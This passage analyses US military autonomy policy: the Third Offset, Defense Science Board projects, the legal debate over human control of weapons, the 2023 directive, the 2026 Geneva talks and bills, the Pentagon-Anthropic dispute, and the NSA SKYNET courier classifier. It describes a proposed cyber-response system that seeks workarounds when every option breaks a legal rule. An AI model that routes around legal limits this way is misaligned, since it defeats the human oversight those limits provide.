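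The comparison is weaker than he made it sound. In chess, unlike war, players see the whole board, the rules stay fixed, and no opponent feeds false positions to the computer. The two amateurs also had time to consult their machines and disagree with them. A commander planning tomorrow's operations has that time too, but a ship's crew with 20 seconds to decide does not. The chess result therefore supports human-machine teaming only for decisions where speed matters least.

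### Five building blocks

Work divided the Third Offset's technology into five parts, which he called building blocks:

- Learning systems would take on work that people do too slowly. The NGA had a programme called Coherence Out of Chaos to make sense of the data coming down from satellites and point analysts to whatever deserved a closer look.
- Human-machine collaboration meant using computers to help people decide. The F-35 fighter combines data from all around the aircraft and displays the result inside the pilot's helmet.
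- Assisted human operations meant equipment that helps a person perform a task, much as a car warns a driver who drifts out of lane. Work expected infantry to wear electronics with combat apps and displays.
- Human-machine combat teaming paired crews with unmanned vehicles. The army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate together.
- Networked semi-autonomous weapons would keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying its Small Diameter Bomb to find its target without GPS.

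Several of the Third Offset's five parts need no machine learning, so spending on it is a poor measure of spending on machine learning. Learning mattered most in the network that was to connect them. Work described seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One flies high and watches how the ships defend themselves. If it sees something that isn't in its stored library, it reports this to the network, where a learning system proposes a change of tactics. The mission commander adjusts the plan, and the next seven missiles receive new software before launch. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon about whether anyone could perfect such a network and protect it from attack.

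Work told his December audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for war games, experiments and demonstrations. Captain Brent Sadler, a navy officer who supported the strategy, described a much smaller request in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (2016). He wrote that the Pentagon sought $18 billion over five years, including $3.6 billion in 2017. That was about 0.6 per cent of the year's defence budget. Only $3 billion of the five-year total was for human-machine teaming. Work may have meant several years' spending or a broader list of projects, but he referred to a single budget. Breaking Defense reported that General Mark Milley, the army's chief of staff, who spoke after Work, said "the problem is money", not technology or ideas.

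Work's condition for all five parts was that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". At Brookings he explained this with a story from the Pacific War. Before a search for the Japanese fleet, an American air commander told his pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, otherwise a heavy cruiser, and so on down the list. Work said that an autonomous weapon would follow the same kind of list. A person would choose the kinds of ship to attack and their order of priority, and the weapon would choose which ship to hit. Such a weapon is an autonomous weapon system by the definition used in the weapons debate, so his condition allowed machines more choice than it first suggests.

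### The Defense Science Board's ten projects

Much of Work's confidence came from the Defense Science Board's study of autonomy. In November 2014 the Pentagon's head of acquisition had asked the Board to identify the scientific, engineering and policy obstacles to wider use of autonomy. The premise was that wider use was desirable, so the Board's recommendation to speed up adoption is less surprising than it looks.

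The Defense Science Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, but conceded that this was difficult to quantify. In November 2015, Work said that every member of the study believed AI had reached an inflection point, but that they could not prove it. He was reassured that three other Pentagon reviews agreed with one another 70 to 75 per cent of the time. However, the Pentagon had run all three, so their agreement may have reflected shared assumptions.

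The Board's best evidence came from business. American payment-card companies checked more than 1,200 transactions a second and identified fraud within 10 milliseconds. Google reported that learned classifiers had cut the number of accounts spammers took over by 99.5 per cent. The Board also explained why such success might not carry over to war. Companies can simplify the environments their machines work in, leave hard cases to people, and usually operate without an enemy. Fraud and account theft involve opponents who adapt, so they are stronger examples than warehouse robots. But customers report fraudulent payments, which gives banks ground truth that intelligence agencies often lack.

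Work responded to the lack of proof by saying that the money would be spent on finding out whether his five building blocks worked. The war games and demonstrations were meant to test them before anyone bought them in quantity. That is a reasonable answer, as long as a poor result could still stop a programme.

The Board said autonomy is most valuable when decisions must be fast, data are plentiful and varied, communications are unreliable, the action is complex, the mission is dangerous, or the mission lasts longer than people can endure. Autonomy would help under these conditions if it worked, but the list doesn't show where it does. Unreliable communications are also a reason for caution, because people can't stop a machine if they lose contact with it.

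With budgets tight, the Board proposed no major new weapons. It recommended ten demonstrations but ranked them all below the general work of building trust and improving tests. One demonstration, costing about $50 million a year for two or three years, was an automated response to cyberattacks. The Pentagon already had a system called Tutelage, which inspected more than three million packets of data a second on its unclassified network. The Board wanted to add sensors in American networks, in third parties' computers that attackers had hijacked, and in the attackers' own systems. Software would then list the ways to stop an attack and check each against the law and the rules of engagement. The system could carry out a permitted option by itself. If every option broke a rule, the software would identify the rule and look for a workaround or request a waiver.

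As with MonsterMind, the speed of cyberattacks favours automation, but many legal rules require judgement. A program can check whether an address is on a forbidden list much more easily than it can judge whether a counterattack would do disproportionate harm to the owner of a hijacked computer.

Another project, costing $60 million over three years, was a mobile minefield. An unmanned submarine nearly 100 feet long would travel to a harbour or strait and release torpedoes, which would wait or search the area. Each would compare the sounds and radio signals of passing ships with stored signatures and steer towards any that matched. The Board planned to begin with surface craft, then move underwater, and finally have the large submarine deliver the torpedoes. The torpedoes would carry dummy charges throughout. The Board warned that existing commercial vehicles were generally too slow to intercept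 a ship and might carry too little explosive to sink one.

A person would send a message to switch the minefield on, though it is hard to send messages underwater without revealing the minefield's position. Recognition software would then choose which ships to attack. The Board hoped such weapons could tell fishing boats from warships, and the whole project depends on that ability.

### More data than analysts could view

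In *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age* (2018), Cortney Weinbaum of the research organisation RAND and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, wrote that the Pentagon intended to field thousands of unmanned aircraft, ships and ground vehicles without a clear plan for analysing what they collected. Insiders called such a glut of data a "success catastrophe". Weinbaum and Shanahan wanted algorithms to sort the data first so that analysts could spend their time on the hardest problems.

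Officials often said they had too much data, but less often gave figures. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said the Islamic State's supporters put out 90,000 social-media posts a day. At a minute per post, reading them would take nearly 190 people a full working day. The Defense Science Board reported that special forces routinely seized terabytes of data on phones and computers. Existing methods mainly searched the text and left pictures, video and sound largely unexamined. The Board proposed spending $20 million to $30 million to combine commercial tools for translation, speech and image recognition, so that analysts could map a network of people within hours or days instead of weeks or months.

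Aircraft were also collecting more video than any available radio link could carry. New cameras such as Gorgon Stare and ARGUS watched wide areas at high resolution, and their output was growing faster than the capacity to send it to the ground. Hiring more analysts would not have helped, because they could not see video that stayed on the aircraft. The Board recommended an $80 million project to put the screening software on board an unmanned aircraft the size of a business jet. The software would first pick out objects such as vehicles and people, then work out how they were related, and eventually estimate what threat they posed. In a large air exercise, it would look for anti-aircraft missiles, and the information it transmitted was supposed to include the target more than 90 per cent of the time.

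That goal amounts to a miss rate below 10 per cent. The Board's only limit on false alarms was what the radio link could carry. If the software misses a missile launcher, analysts on the ground cannot catch the mistake in time, because the picture is still on the aircraft. The Board did want the full recordings kept, but for recalibrating and retraining the software.

Despite this risk, the data-volume argument is easier to accept than the argument about speed in battle, because an incorrect flag usually wastes only an analyst's time. Even a mediocre classifier can be useful if nobody would otherwise look at the material, as long as people do not assume that whatever it passed over is harmless.

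Machine learning was not the only remedy. Weinbaum and Shanahan complained that intelligence data was stored in incompatible formats on systems that could not exchange it. Common standards would have helped analysts even without machine learning, and a classifier would have needed access to the data too. Weinbaum and Shanahan also accepted that more collection does not necessarily produce better intelligence, and that analysts who depended on large quantities of data might struggle against an enemy who produced little. Agencies with too much video could have flown fewer cameras, but neither they nor the Board proposed this.

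### A lead that rivals could copy

In the 1970s the Pentagon could assume that the Soviet Union would be slow to copy its new electronics. Work said openly that nobody could assume the same about AI. Commercial companies were making most of the advances, so the technology would be available to everyone. The Defense Science Board found a small drone with autonomous flight control, live video and a heat sensor selling for $400 on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. China was also testing an unmanned submarine, the Haiyan, that could travel 1,000 kilometres and stay out for 30 days.

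The evidence about Russia was weaker. In December 2015 Work quoted General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, as having "recently" predicted fully robotic units that could fight independently. Sadler traced the words to a February 2013 article, so Work was citing a forecast that was nearly three years old.

Work thought the United States could stay ahead of what he called fast followers by moving quickly. He compared the situation with the years between the world wars, when many countries had aircraft, radios and tanks, and the advantage went to those who combined them best. He also thought the United States had an advantage in its people, because authoritarian governments would distrust their own soldiers and automate everything, as Soviet planners had intended to do, while young Americans would improvise. If rivals copied the American approach, they would have to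 give junior officers more freedom, and Work thought this might even make their armed forces more democratic.

Breaking Defense cited Germany as a counterexample, since dictatorship had not prevented military improvisation there. Imperial Germany developed small-unit infiltration tactics that relied on initiative, and Nazi Germany extended them to tanks. Work promised only an advantage in people at the start of the competition. By early 2017, he had ruled out another lead of 30 or 40 years and said that American forces should be ready for surprises (Eliason, 2017, *An Interview with Robert O. Work*).

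The fast-follower objection weakens the promise of an offset more than it weakens the case for adoption. If rivals will have these systems anyway, a country that abstains falls behind. But adopting them then brings less benefit than Work's history of offsets suggests, because each side spends money to keep up with the other. Both might do better to agree on limits, if each could check that the other was complying.

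### Less time to stop a crisis

The confusion that Boyd wanted to cause in an enemy is dangerous in a crisis, because leaders need time to find out what has happened and call a halt. If one country's systems can respond to an attack within seconds, its rival can no longer risk taking minutes, so it also delegates more decisions to machines. A false alarm on one side could then set off a real response on the other before either government understood what was happening. Both this argument and Work's case for speed are about a kind of war that nobody had yet fought.

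Supporters of the technology recognized some of its risks. Weinbaum and Shanahan wondered whether people would still have minutes to make a decision in wars between algorithms. Sadler wrote that staying inside an adversary's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) required machines that engaged targets ever faster, and that this reduced direct human control. He also warned that a government risking fewer of its own soldiers might go to war more readily.

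Advocates of rapid adoption also answered objections. Work told the Brookings audience that he could imagine giving machines authority only in cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence, where speed was critical. Sadler argued that the Third Offset could cancel the advantage of attacking first, and that unmanned vehicles would give leaders more options short of full-scale war.

This argument is convincing for missile defence. Commanders whose ship can survive the first salvo have less reason to fire before they are sure, so an automatic defence may give them time. The argument is weaker for cyber operations, because the Defense Science Board's proposed system could strike the attacker's own equipment, and the government that was hit might not see that as defence. Work also intended to keep some capabilities secret so that rivals would wonder what the United States was holding back.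 That secrecy may discourage an attack in peacetime, but during a crisis it would make it harder for rivals to tell an automatic response from one that a president had ordered.

Work told Eliason that autonomy was "a bit of a double-edged sword." He said that once engineers had built it into robotic systems, the Pentagon would still have to debate how to keep people involved in decisions to kill.

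## The dispute over legal limits on machine decisions

Since 2012, lawyers, campaigners and diplomats had been having the debate that Work described. Almost all agreed that people had to remain responsible for killing in war. Campaigners thought this required a new treaty, while the American and British governments thought existing law was enough.

### The case for binding limits

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its premises were that almost nobody accepts a machine that applies force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The group used the word "meaningful" to exclude that kind of approval.

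In a 2016 paper for diplomats, the group proposed four elements of such control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended result, the way the technology works and the surroundings in which it will operate.
- A person acts at the right time and can still step in afterwards.
- Somebody is accountable for what happens.

On this approach, how long a weapon operates and how large an area it covers matter as much as its software. A commander who releases a weapon over empty sea for ten minutes can predict fairly well what it will hit. He can't do so if he releases it over a city for a whole day, because people and vehicles will move after he makes his decision.

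Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, concentrated on whom a court could hold accountable if a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully. A court could not punish the weapon, because it has no intentions and no sentence could deter it. It could convict a commander who deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime, but such cases would be rare. Programmers would seldom have intended the killing, or even foreseen it.

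Prosecutors might then try command responsibility, the rule that makes superiors liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch thought the rule would fail here because a machine has no mental state and so cannot commit a crime for which its commander could be liable. Even if a court ignored that problem, the commander might have had no reason to expect the attack, or might have lost contact with the weapon before it happened.

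Families of people killed by autonomous weapons would also find it hard to sue. American law shields the military from claims over its choice of weapons, its wartime combat and its acts abroad, and it protects contractors who build to the government's specifications. A family that overcame those barriers would still have to prove a defect in very complex software. A no-fault fund could compensate families, but it would not blame anyone for the deaths.

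Some lawyers suggested allowing autonomous weapons only in places without civilians. Human Rights Watch replied that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe strikes on a lone target in an empty desert, yet even generally responsible armies used these munitions widely in populated areas. The group therefore wanted a complete ban. It expected such a ban to be easier to enforce and to stigmatise the weapons even among states that never joined.

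AI researchers were more worried about an arms race. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, released their open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The signatories, who included Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Stephen Hawking, expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years rather than decades. They argued that if one major power developed the weapons, others would follow. They also argued that because the weapons needed no rare materials, they would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles and eventually reach terrorists and dictators. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

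Evan Ackerman objected in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that no ban could stop people from building armed robots out of cheap parts. Russell and two other signatories answered that the ban on chemical weapons was worth having even though many chemists could make them. Their reply is fair about mass production but less convincing about verification, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software.

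The parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2015. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan were among the states that wanted a ban, and Bolivia and Ghana joined them. Campaigners had a precedent, since the convention had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them. But none of these five states was a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so a ban would mainly have restricted other countries. The meeting had no power to adopt rules, and in November the parties agreed only to meet again.

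### The case that existing law is enough

The Pentagon already had its own rules in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch, it was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons announced by any country. The directive classified weapons by how much they do without a person and what they are used against.

| Kind of weapon | What the 2012 directive allowed | Approval |
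|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile | Force, including lethal force, against targets an operator has selected | Normal procurement process |
| Autonomous but human-supervised, such as Phalanx | Defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but never selecting people as targets | Normal procurement process |
| Autonomous and non-lethal, such as some jammers | Non-physical attack on equipment | Normal procurement process |
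| Any other use | Nothing without special approval | Senior review |

In the senior review, the Pentagon's heads of policy and of acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve a weapon before formal development and again before anyone fielded it. They had to be satisfied, among other things, that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended or else stop and request instructions, and that testers had tried it under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive every requirement except the legal review.

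The directive allowed a weapon that found and attacked people by itself if the three officials agreed, although newspapers often described it as a ban on killer robots. The directive also excluded cyber operations, so it would not have restricted the automated counterattacks the Defense Science Board later proposed.

The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was that the people using them could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any attack. American diplomats preferred this wording to "meaningful human control", and in a 2018 paper they explained that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. When 60 missiles approach a warship, the captain exercises judgement by switching the Aegis defence system to automatic, although he does not control each shot. Ash Carter, who signed the directive as deputy secretary, later promised as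 Defense Secretary that a human being would always be "in charge of the decision about the use of force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*. For the captain, that decision is switching Aegis to automatic.

In June 2015 the Pentagon's lawyers published a Law of War Manual, which stated that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and that an inanimate object cannot have an obligation. Under the manual, the person using a weapon must therefore judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, and must not use the weapon where they expect it to be. The weapon itself does not have to be able to make that judgement. The manual added that more autonomy may require more precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or making it switch itself off after a set time.

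Supporters of this position also argued on humanitarian grounds that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons eventually made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, pointed out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. A robot feels none of these and can hold its fire when it is in danger. Human Rights Watch accepted that a robot would not be afraid or angry, but replied that it would have no compassion either.

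Another safeguard was the weapons review, the legal check a state makes before it fields a new weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and the campaign group took its name from this article. The United States never joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Lawyers ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target, and whether a treaty prohibits it. American diplomats in Geneva wanted states to improve these reviews instead of negotiating a ban. But many parties to the protocol are not known to carry out regular reviews, and the states that do usually keep the results secret.

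Britain had joined the protocol and took much the same view. The Foreign Office told the Guardian in April 2015 that it saw no need for a prohibition because international humanitarian law already regulated the subject sufficiently. It added that Britain was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and that people would always oversee its weapons. But British military doctrine from 2011 counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing machine could do. So Britain could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons even though it owned the Brimstone missile, which could search an area for tanks.

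### Who answers for an unpredictable failure

Much of the disagreement about accountability comes from whether the weapon is treated as a soldier or as equipment. Human Rights Watch applied command responsibility, which covers crimes by subordinates, because an autonomous weapon resembles a soldier in some ways. The Pentagon treated the weapon as equipment. On that view, the commander answers directly for the attack, as he would for an artillery barrage, and it doesn't matter that a machine cannot commit a crime, which removes a large part of the argument in *Mind the Gap*.

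An autonomous weapon can kill civilians without any individual being guilty of a crime. Suppose a weapon passes its tests, a careful commander sends it after tanks, and it destroys a school bus for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Nobody intended the deaths or was reckless. Ordinary weapons cause similar accidents, for example when a bomb's steering fin jams, and the law does not treat every accident as a crime. The state may still owe compensation.

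A mechanical fault such as a jammed fin makes one bomb miss a target that a person selected, whereas a flawed classifier can select the wrong target. Every copy of the weapon also has the same flawed classifier.

The manual's answer depends on the commander knowing roughly how the weapon will behave. If nobody can tell him, one reading is that he must not use the weapon, which would make existing law much stricter than the Pentagon's enthusiasm for autonomy suggested. The other is that his ignorance excuses him, which would make the accountability gap real. The manual points towards the stricter reading. But it would be difficult to convict a commander who relied on his own government's approval of the weapon, so the gap probably exists but is narrower than Human Rights Watch claimed.

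### An algorithm that ranks targets

Both sides wrote mainly about weapons, but agencies were introducing software that made recommendations and left the decision to a person. Suppose a program scores 2,000 buildings for signs that an armed group stores rockets there, and shows a duty officer at headquarters the 50 with the highest scores. The officer approves or rejects each one, and aircraft bomb those he approves. The program's precision is 90 per cent, so five of the 50 are ordinary buildings. He approves all 50, so aircraft bomb those five too, one of which is a family's home.

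The Pentagon directive in force in 2015 placed few limits on software that helped find targets. Its glossary let a semi-autonomous weapon identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and prioritize selected ones, provided that the operator decided which to attack. This required no senior review. A program that ran on office computers and was used with standard bombs was arguably not part of a weapon system. A legal weapons review might not have covered it either, because lawyers disagree about whether software that only sorts information is a "means or method of warfare".

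The lawyer would then ask whether the officer, given what he knew, could reasonably believe that the building held rockets, and whether he weighed the likely harm to civilians and took feasible precautions. The score counts as information, much like a tip from an informant. The officer may rely on it if he has good reason to trust it, and he should look for more evidence if he can. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described almost the same test in 2026. Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Corn said investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it.

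The test is sensible but vague, because no rule sets how precise a list has to be. One wrong building in ten might be tolerable for isolated warehouses but indefensible for occupied homes. The 2015 manual also denied that the law presumes a building to be civilian when its status is in doubt. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An officer who has only a score is therefore in a weaker legal position than in 2015.

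An advocate of meaningful human control would ask how the officer made his decision. If he had an hour for the whole list, he spent an average of 72 seconds on each building. If the screen showed him only a score, he could not tell what the score was based on or how often such scores were wrong. He would have had too little information and transparency, and probably too little time, for his approval to count as meaningful control, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked. The same officer using the same program might meet the standard if he had recent images, the reasons for each score, the known error rate and a full day.

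Whether an officer has enough time and information to judge a target is a better question than whether a human is in the loop. But the proposed bans would probably not have applied to a program that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit weapons with no human in the loop, and the open letter exempted weapons for which people make all targeting decisions. A campaigner could argue that a hurried approval is not a decision, so the program and the bomb together form an autonomous weapon. To enforce that reading, states would have had to agree on how much time and information an officer needs, which is much harder to write into a treaty than a ban on a type of machine.

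The defendant in this case is easy to identify because the officer approved the strike. But he may take the blame for an error he could not have detected, while the people who set the program's threshold and decided what the screen would display are never questioned. Existing law gives him a duty, and the term "meaningful human control" describes the conditions he needs to fulfil it. In 2015 neither side had a specific rule requiring the headquarters to provide those conditions.

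### The directive's revision in 2023

The directive lasted longer than most people expected. Its terms set it to expire in November 2022 unless the Department of Defense renewed it or certified it as current. The department made limited changes in 2017 and replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January 2023. The announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), listed advances in technology among the reasons for the update but said the core of the policy was unchanged. The new version kept the senior review and the phrase about appropriate human judgement, and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help officials with reviews.

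Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically and called it an inadequate response to the risks. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, published an annotated copy of the new text.

The 2023 directive was still in effect in May 2026, according to Lyngaas, and still did not define "appropriate". By then the American military was using AI to flag possible targets in its war with Iran. A Pentagon official said that responsibility for any AI tool's lawful use lay with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This extends the 2015 manual's position from weapons to software. It assigns responsibility without specifying how much checking is enough. Lyngaas found that the law made commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but otherwise set no explicit limit on where in the kill chain the military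 could use AI.

### Eleven more years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks moved from informal meetings to a formal group of government experts, which began work in 2017. The group had to decide by consensus, so any one government could block a result. Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. The experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference that November, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but they left open whether it would be binding.

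Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the conference start negotiating a set of rules. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. Early on 21 November the conference settled for two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

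Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the 2015 letter, complained that states had only agreed to talk for a fourteenth year. Both descriptions are accurate, because states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but the governments that mattered most had still not accepted any obligation. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Support for a treaty had grown enormously since 2015, but it didn't produce one because the forum works by consensus. Some observers now want states to negotiate outside the convention, where willing states could agree on strong rules without the main producers.

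The open letter's forecast of when autonomous weapons would arrive has fared better than its campaign to ban them. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely. The claim is difficult to check because public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

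### Bills in Congress

In 2026 some American lawmakers tried to turn parts of the Pentagon's policy into law. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three Senate bills. Elissa Slotkin's would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation and bar the use of AI to authorise a nuclear launch. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior approval for certain high-consequence uses of AI. Adam Schiff's would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force involving AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, and require a new review after any significant change to the AI.

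Schiff's bill comes closest to addressing the problem of the ranked list, because it would require the Pentagon to keep records of how its people chose targets. An investigator could use those records to see what the officer saw and how long he looked at it. However, the bill applies to weapon systems, so the Pentagon could still argue that it does not cover a separate ranking program.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the bill then stalled. On 14 July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, with Democrats opposing it because of the Iran war and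 the size of the budget. Eight days later the House passed its own version, which included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put limits on military AI into the final law (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

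### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Meanwhile the American company Anthropic had tried to set limits by contract on the Pentagon's use of its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. No American law prohibits fully autonomous weapons as such, so the company was asking for stricter limits than the law required. The Pentagon argued that a private firm should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic's defenders answered that a developer should be able to refuse uses it considers unsafe.

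Negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation allowed the government to bar its contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second statute, unlike the first, did not require hostile intent, only that Hegseth's fear be reasonable. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had objected to a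 possible operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

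In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found reasons for it later, and that companies would stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for doing so. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant a rehearing.

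The cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or how much human judgement is appropriate. Still, if the September ruling stands, a company that insists on stricter limits than the law sets risks losing its military business, and the Pentagon can look for a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses". The limits would then depend on what the law forbids, and the dispute would return to Congress and the talks in Geneva.

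## Whether an algorithm can find a few wanted people among millions

A program whose picks are right nine times out of ten is much harder to build when the targets are a few people in a whole country than when they are buildings. The fullest public record of an attempt is *SKYNET*, a set of NSA slides dated 5 June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in May 2015. NSA analysts had searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

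According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA had already found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier through his phone's calling patterns. Those analysts knew which courier they were following, whereas the SKYNET team wanted to find couriers nobody had identified.

### Seven known couriers and 55 million phones

Analysts usually looked for new suspects by contact chaining. They started with a known suspect's phone, listed everyone it had called, and then listed everyone those people had called. This method misses a courier whose phone never contacts a suspect's, so the SKYNET team looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" instead of following call chains.

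The team worked from metadata, which records when and where a call took place and between which numbers, but not what was said. According to a second set of NSA slides, also titled *SKYNET* (2015), the agency acquired these records in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. The team scored every selector (a phone number or SIM card identity) seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all. The number of people was different, because some Pakistanis had several SIM cards and others shared a phone.

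Software calculated 80 features for each selector. The slides list only a few, such as the number of different cell towers a phone had used and its average number of incoming calls per day. Couriers travel, so their phones had used more towers than most.

The training labels came from seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities that the NSA attributed to al-Qaeda couriers. One chart divides the pairs into "local comms" and "remote comms". A courier might carry one phone for each purpose, so the seven pairs may represent fewer than seven people. The team drew 100,000 selectors at random as examples of innocent phones and assumed that none was a target. This shortcut is reasonable because even if 1,000 of the 55 million selectors had belonged to couriers, a random draw of 100,000 would have included only about two.

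To test a classifier, the team removed one of the seven courier pairs, trained on the other six, and checked how highly the removed pair scored. It repeated this for each pair. This method, called cross-validation, avoids testing a program on examples it has already learned from.

### An average courier and a forest of decision trees

The team first tried a simple method based on the centroid, or average, of the known couriers. Suppose there were only two features, and the six training couriers averaged 40 towers a week and two incoming calls a day. A phone with 38 towers and three calls is close to that average, so it scores highly. A phone with five towers and 12 calls is far away and gets a low score. With 80 features, the usual measure of distance is:

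distance = √[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (x₈₀ − c₈₀)²]

Here each x is the phone's value for one feature and each c is the couriers' average for it.

In early tests, the centroid method had an equal error rate of 10 to 20 per cent, which is the false alarm rate and the miss rate at the threshold where the two are equal. The results were much worse when the team compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the NSA's closest allies. The method had probably done better earlier partly because it was distinguishing locals from foreigners, which is easier than distinguishing couriers from other locals, such as lorry drivers.

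An average also describes couriers badly if they work in different ways. If half of them travel constantly and the other half stay at home and receive calls, the average is a moderate amount of travel, which doesn't describe either group.

The team then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a phone used more than 30 towers and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The standard method appears in a leaked file, GCHQ's *What’s the worst that could happen?* (2016):

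1. Draw a random sample of the training examples, allowing the same example to come up more than once.
2. Grow a tree from this sample. At each branch, look at a few randomly chosen features and pick the question that best separates the two classes. Keep splitting, without trimming the tree afterwards.
3. Repeat with new samples until there are many different trees.
4. Run each new phone through every tree and let the trees vote.

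The share of trees that vote "courier" can serve as the phone's score. Each tree can have several branches that end in "courier", so the forest can recognise couriers who travel as well as couriers who wait for calls. But it had only six couriers to learn from. A sample drawn in this way contains on average about 63 per cent of the original examples, so a typical tree would have been trained on only four of them.

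### Results of the experiment

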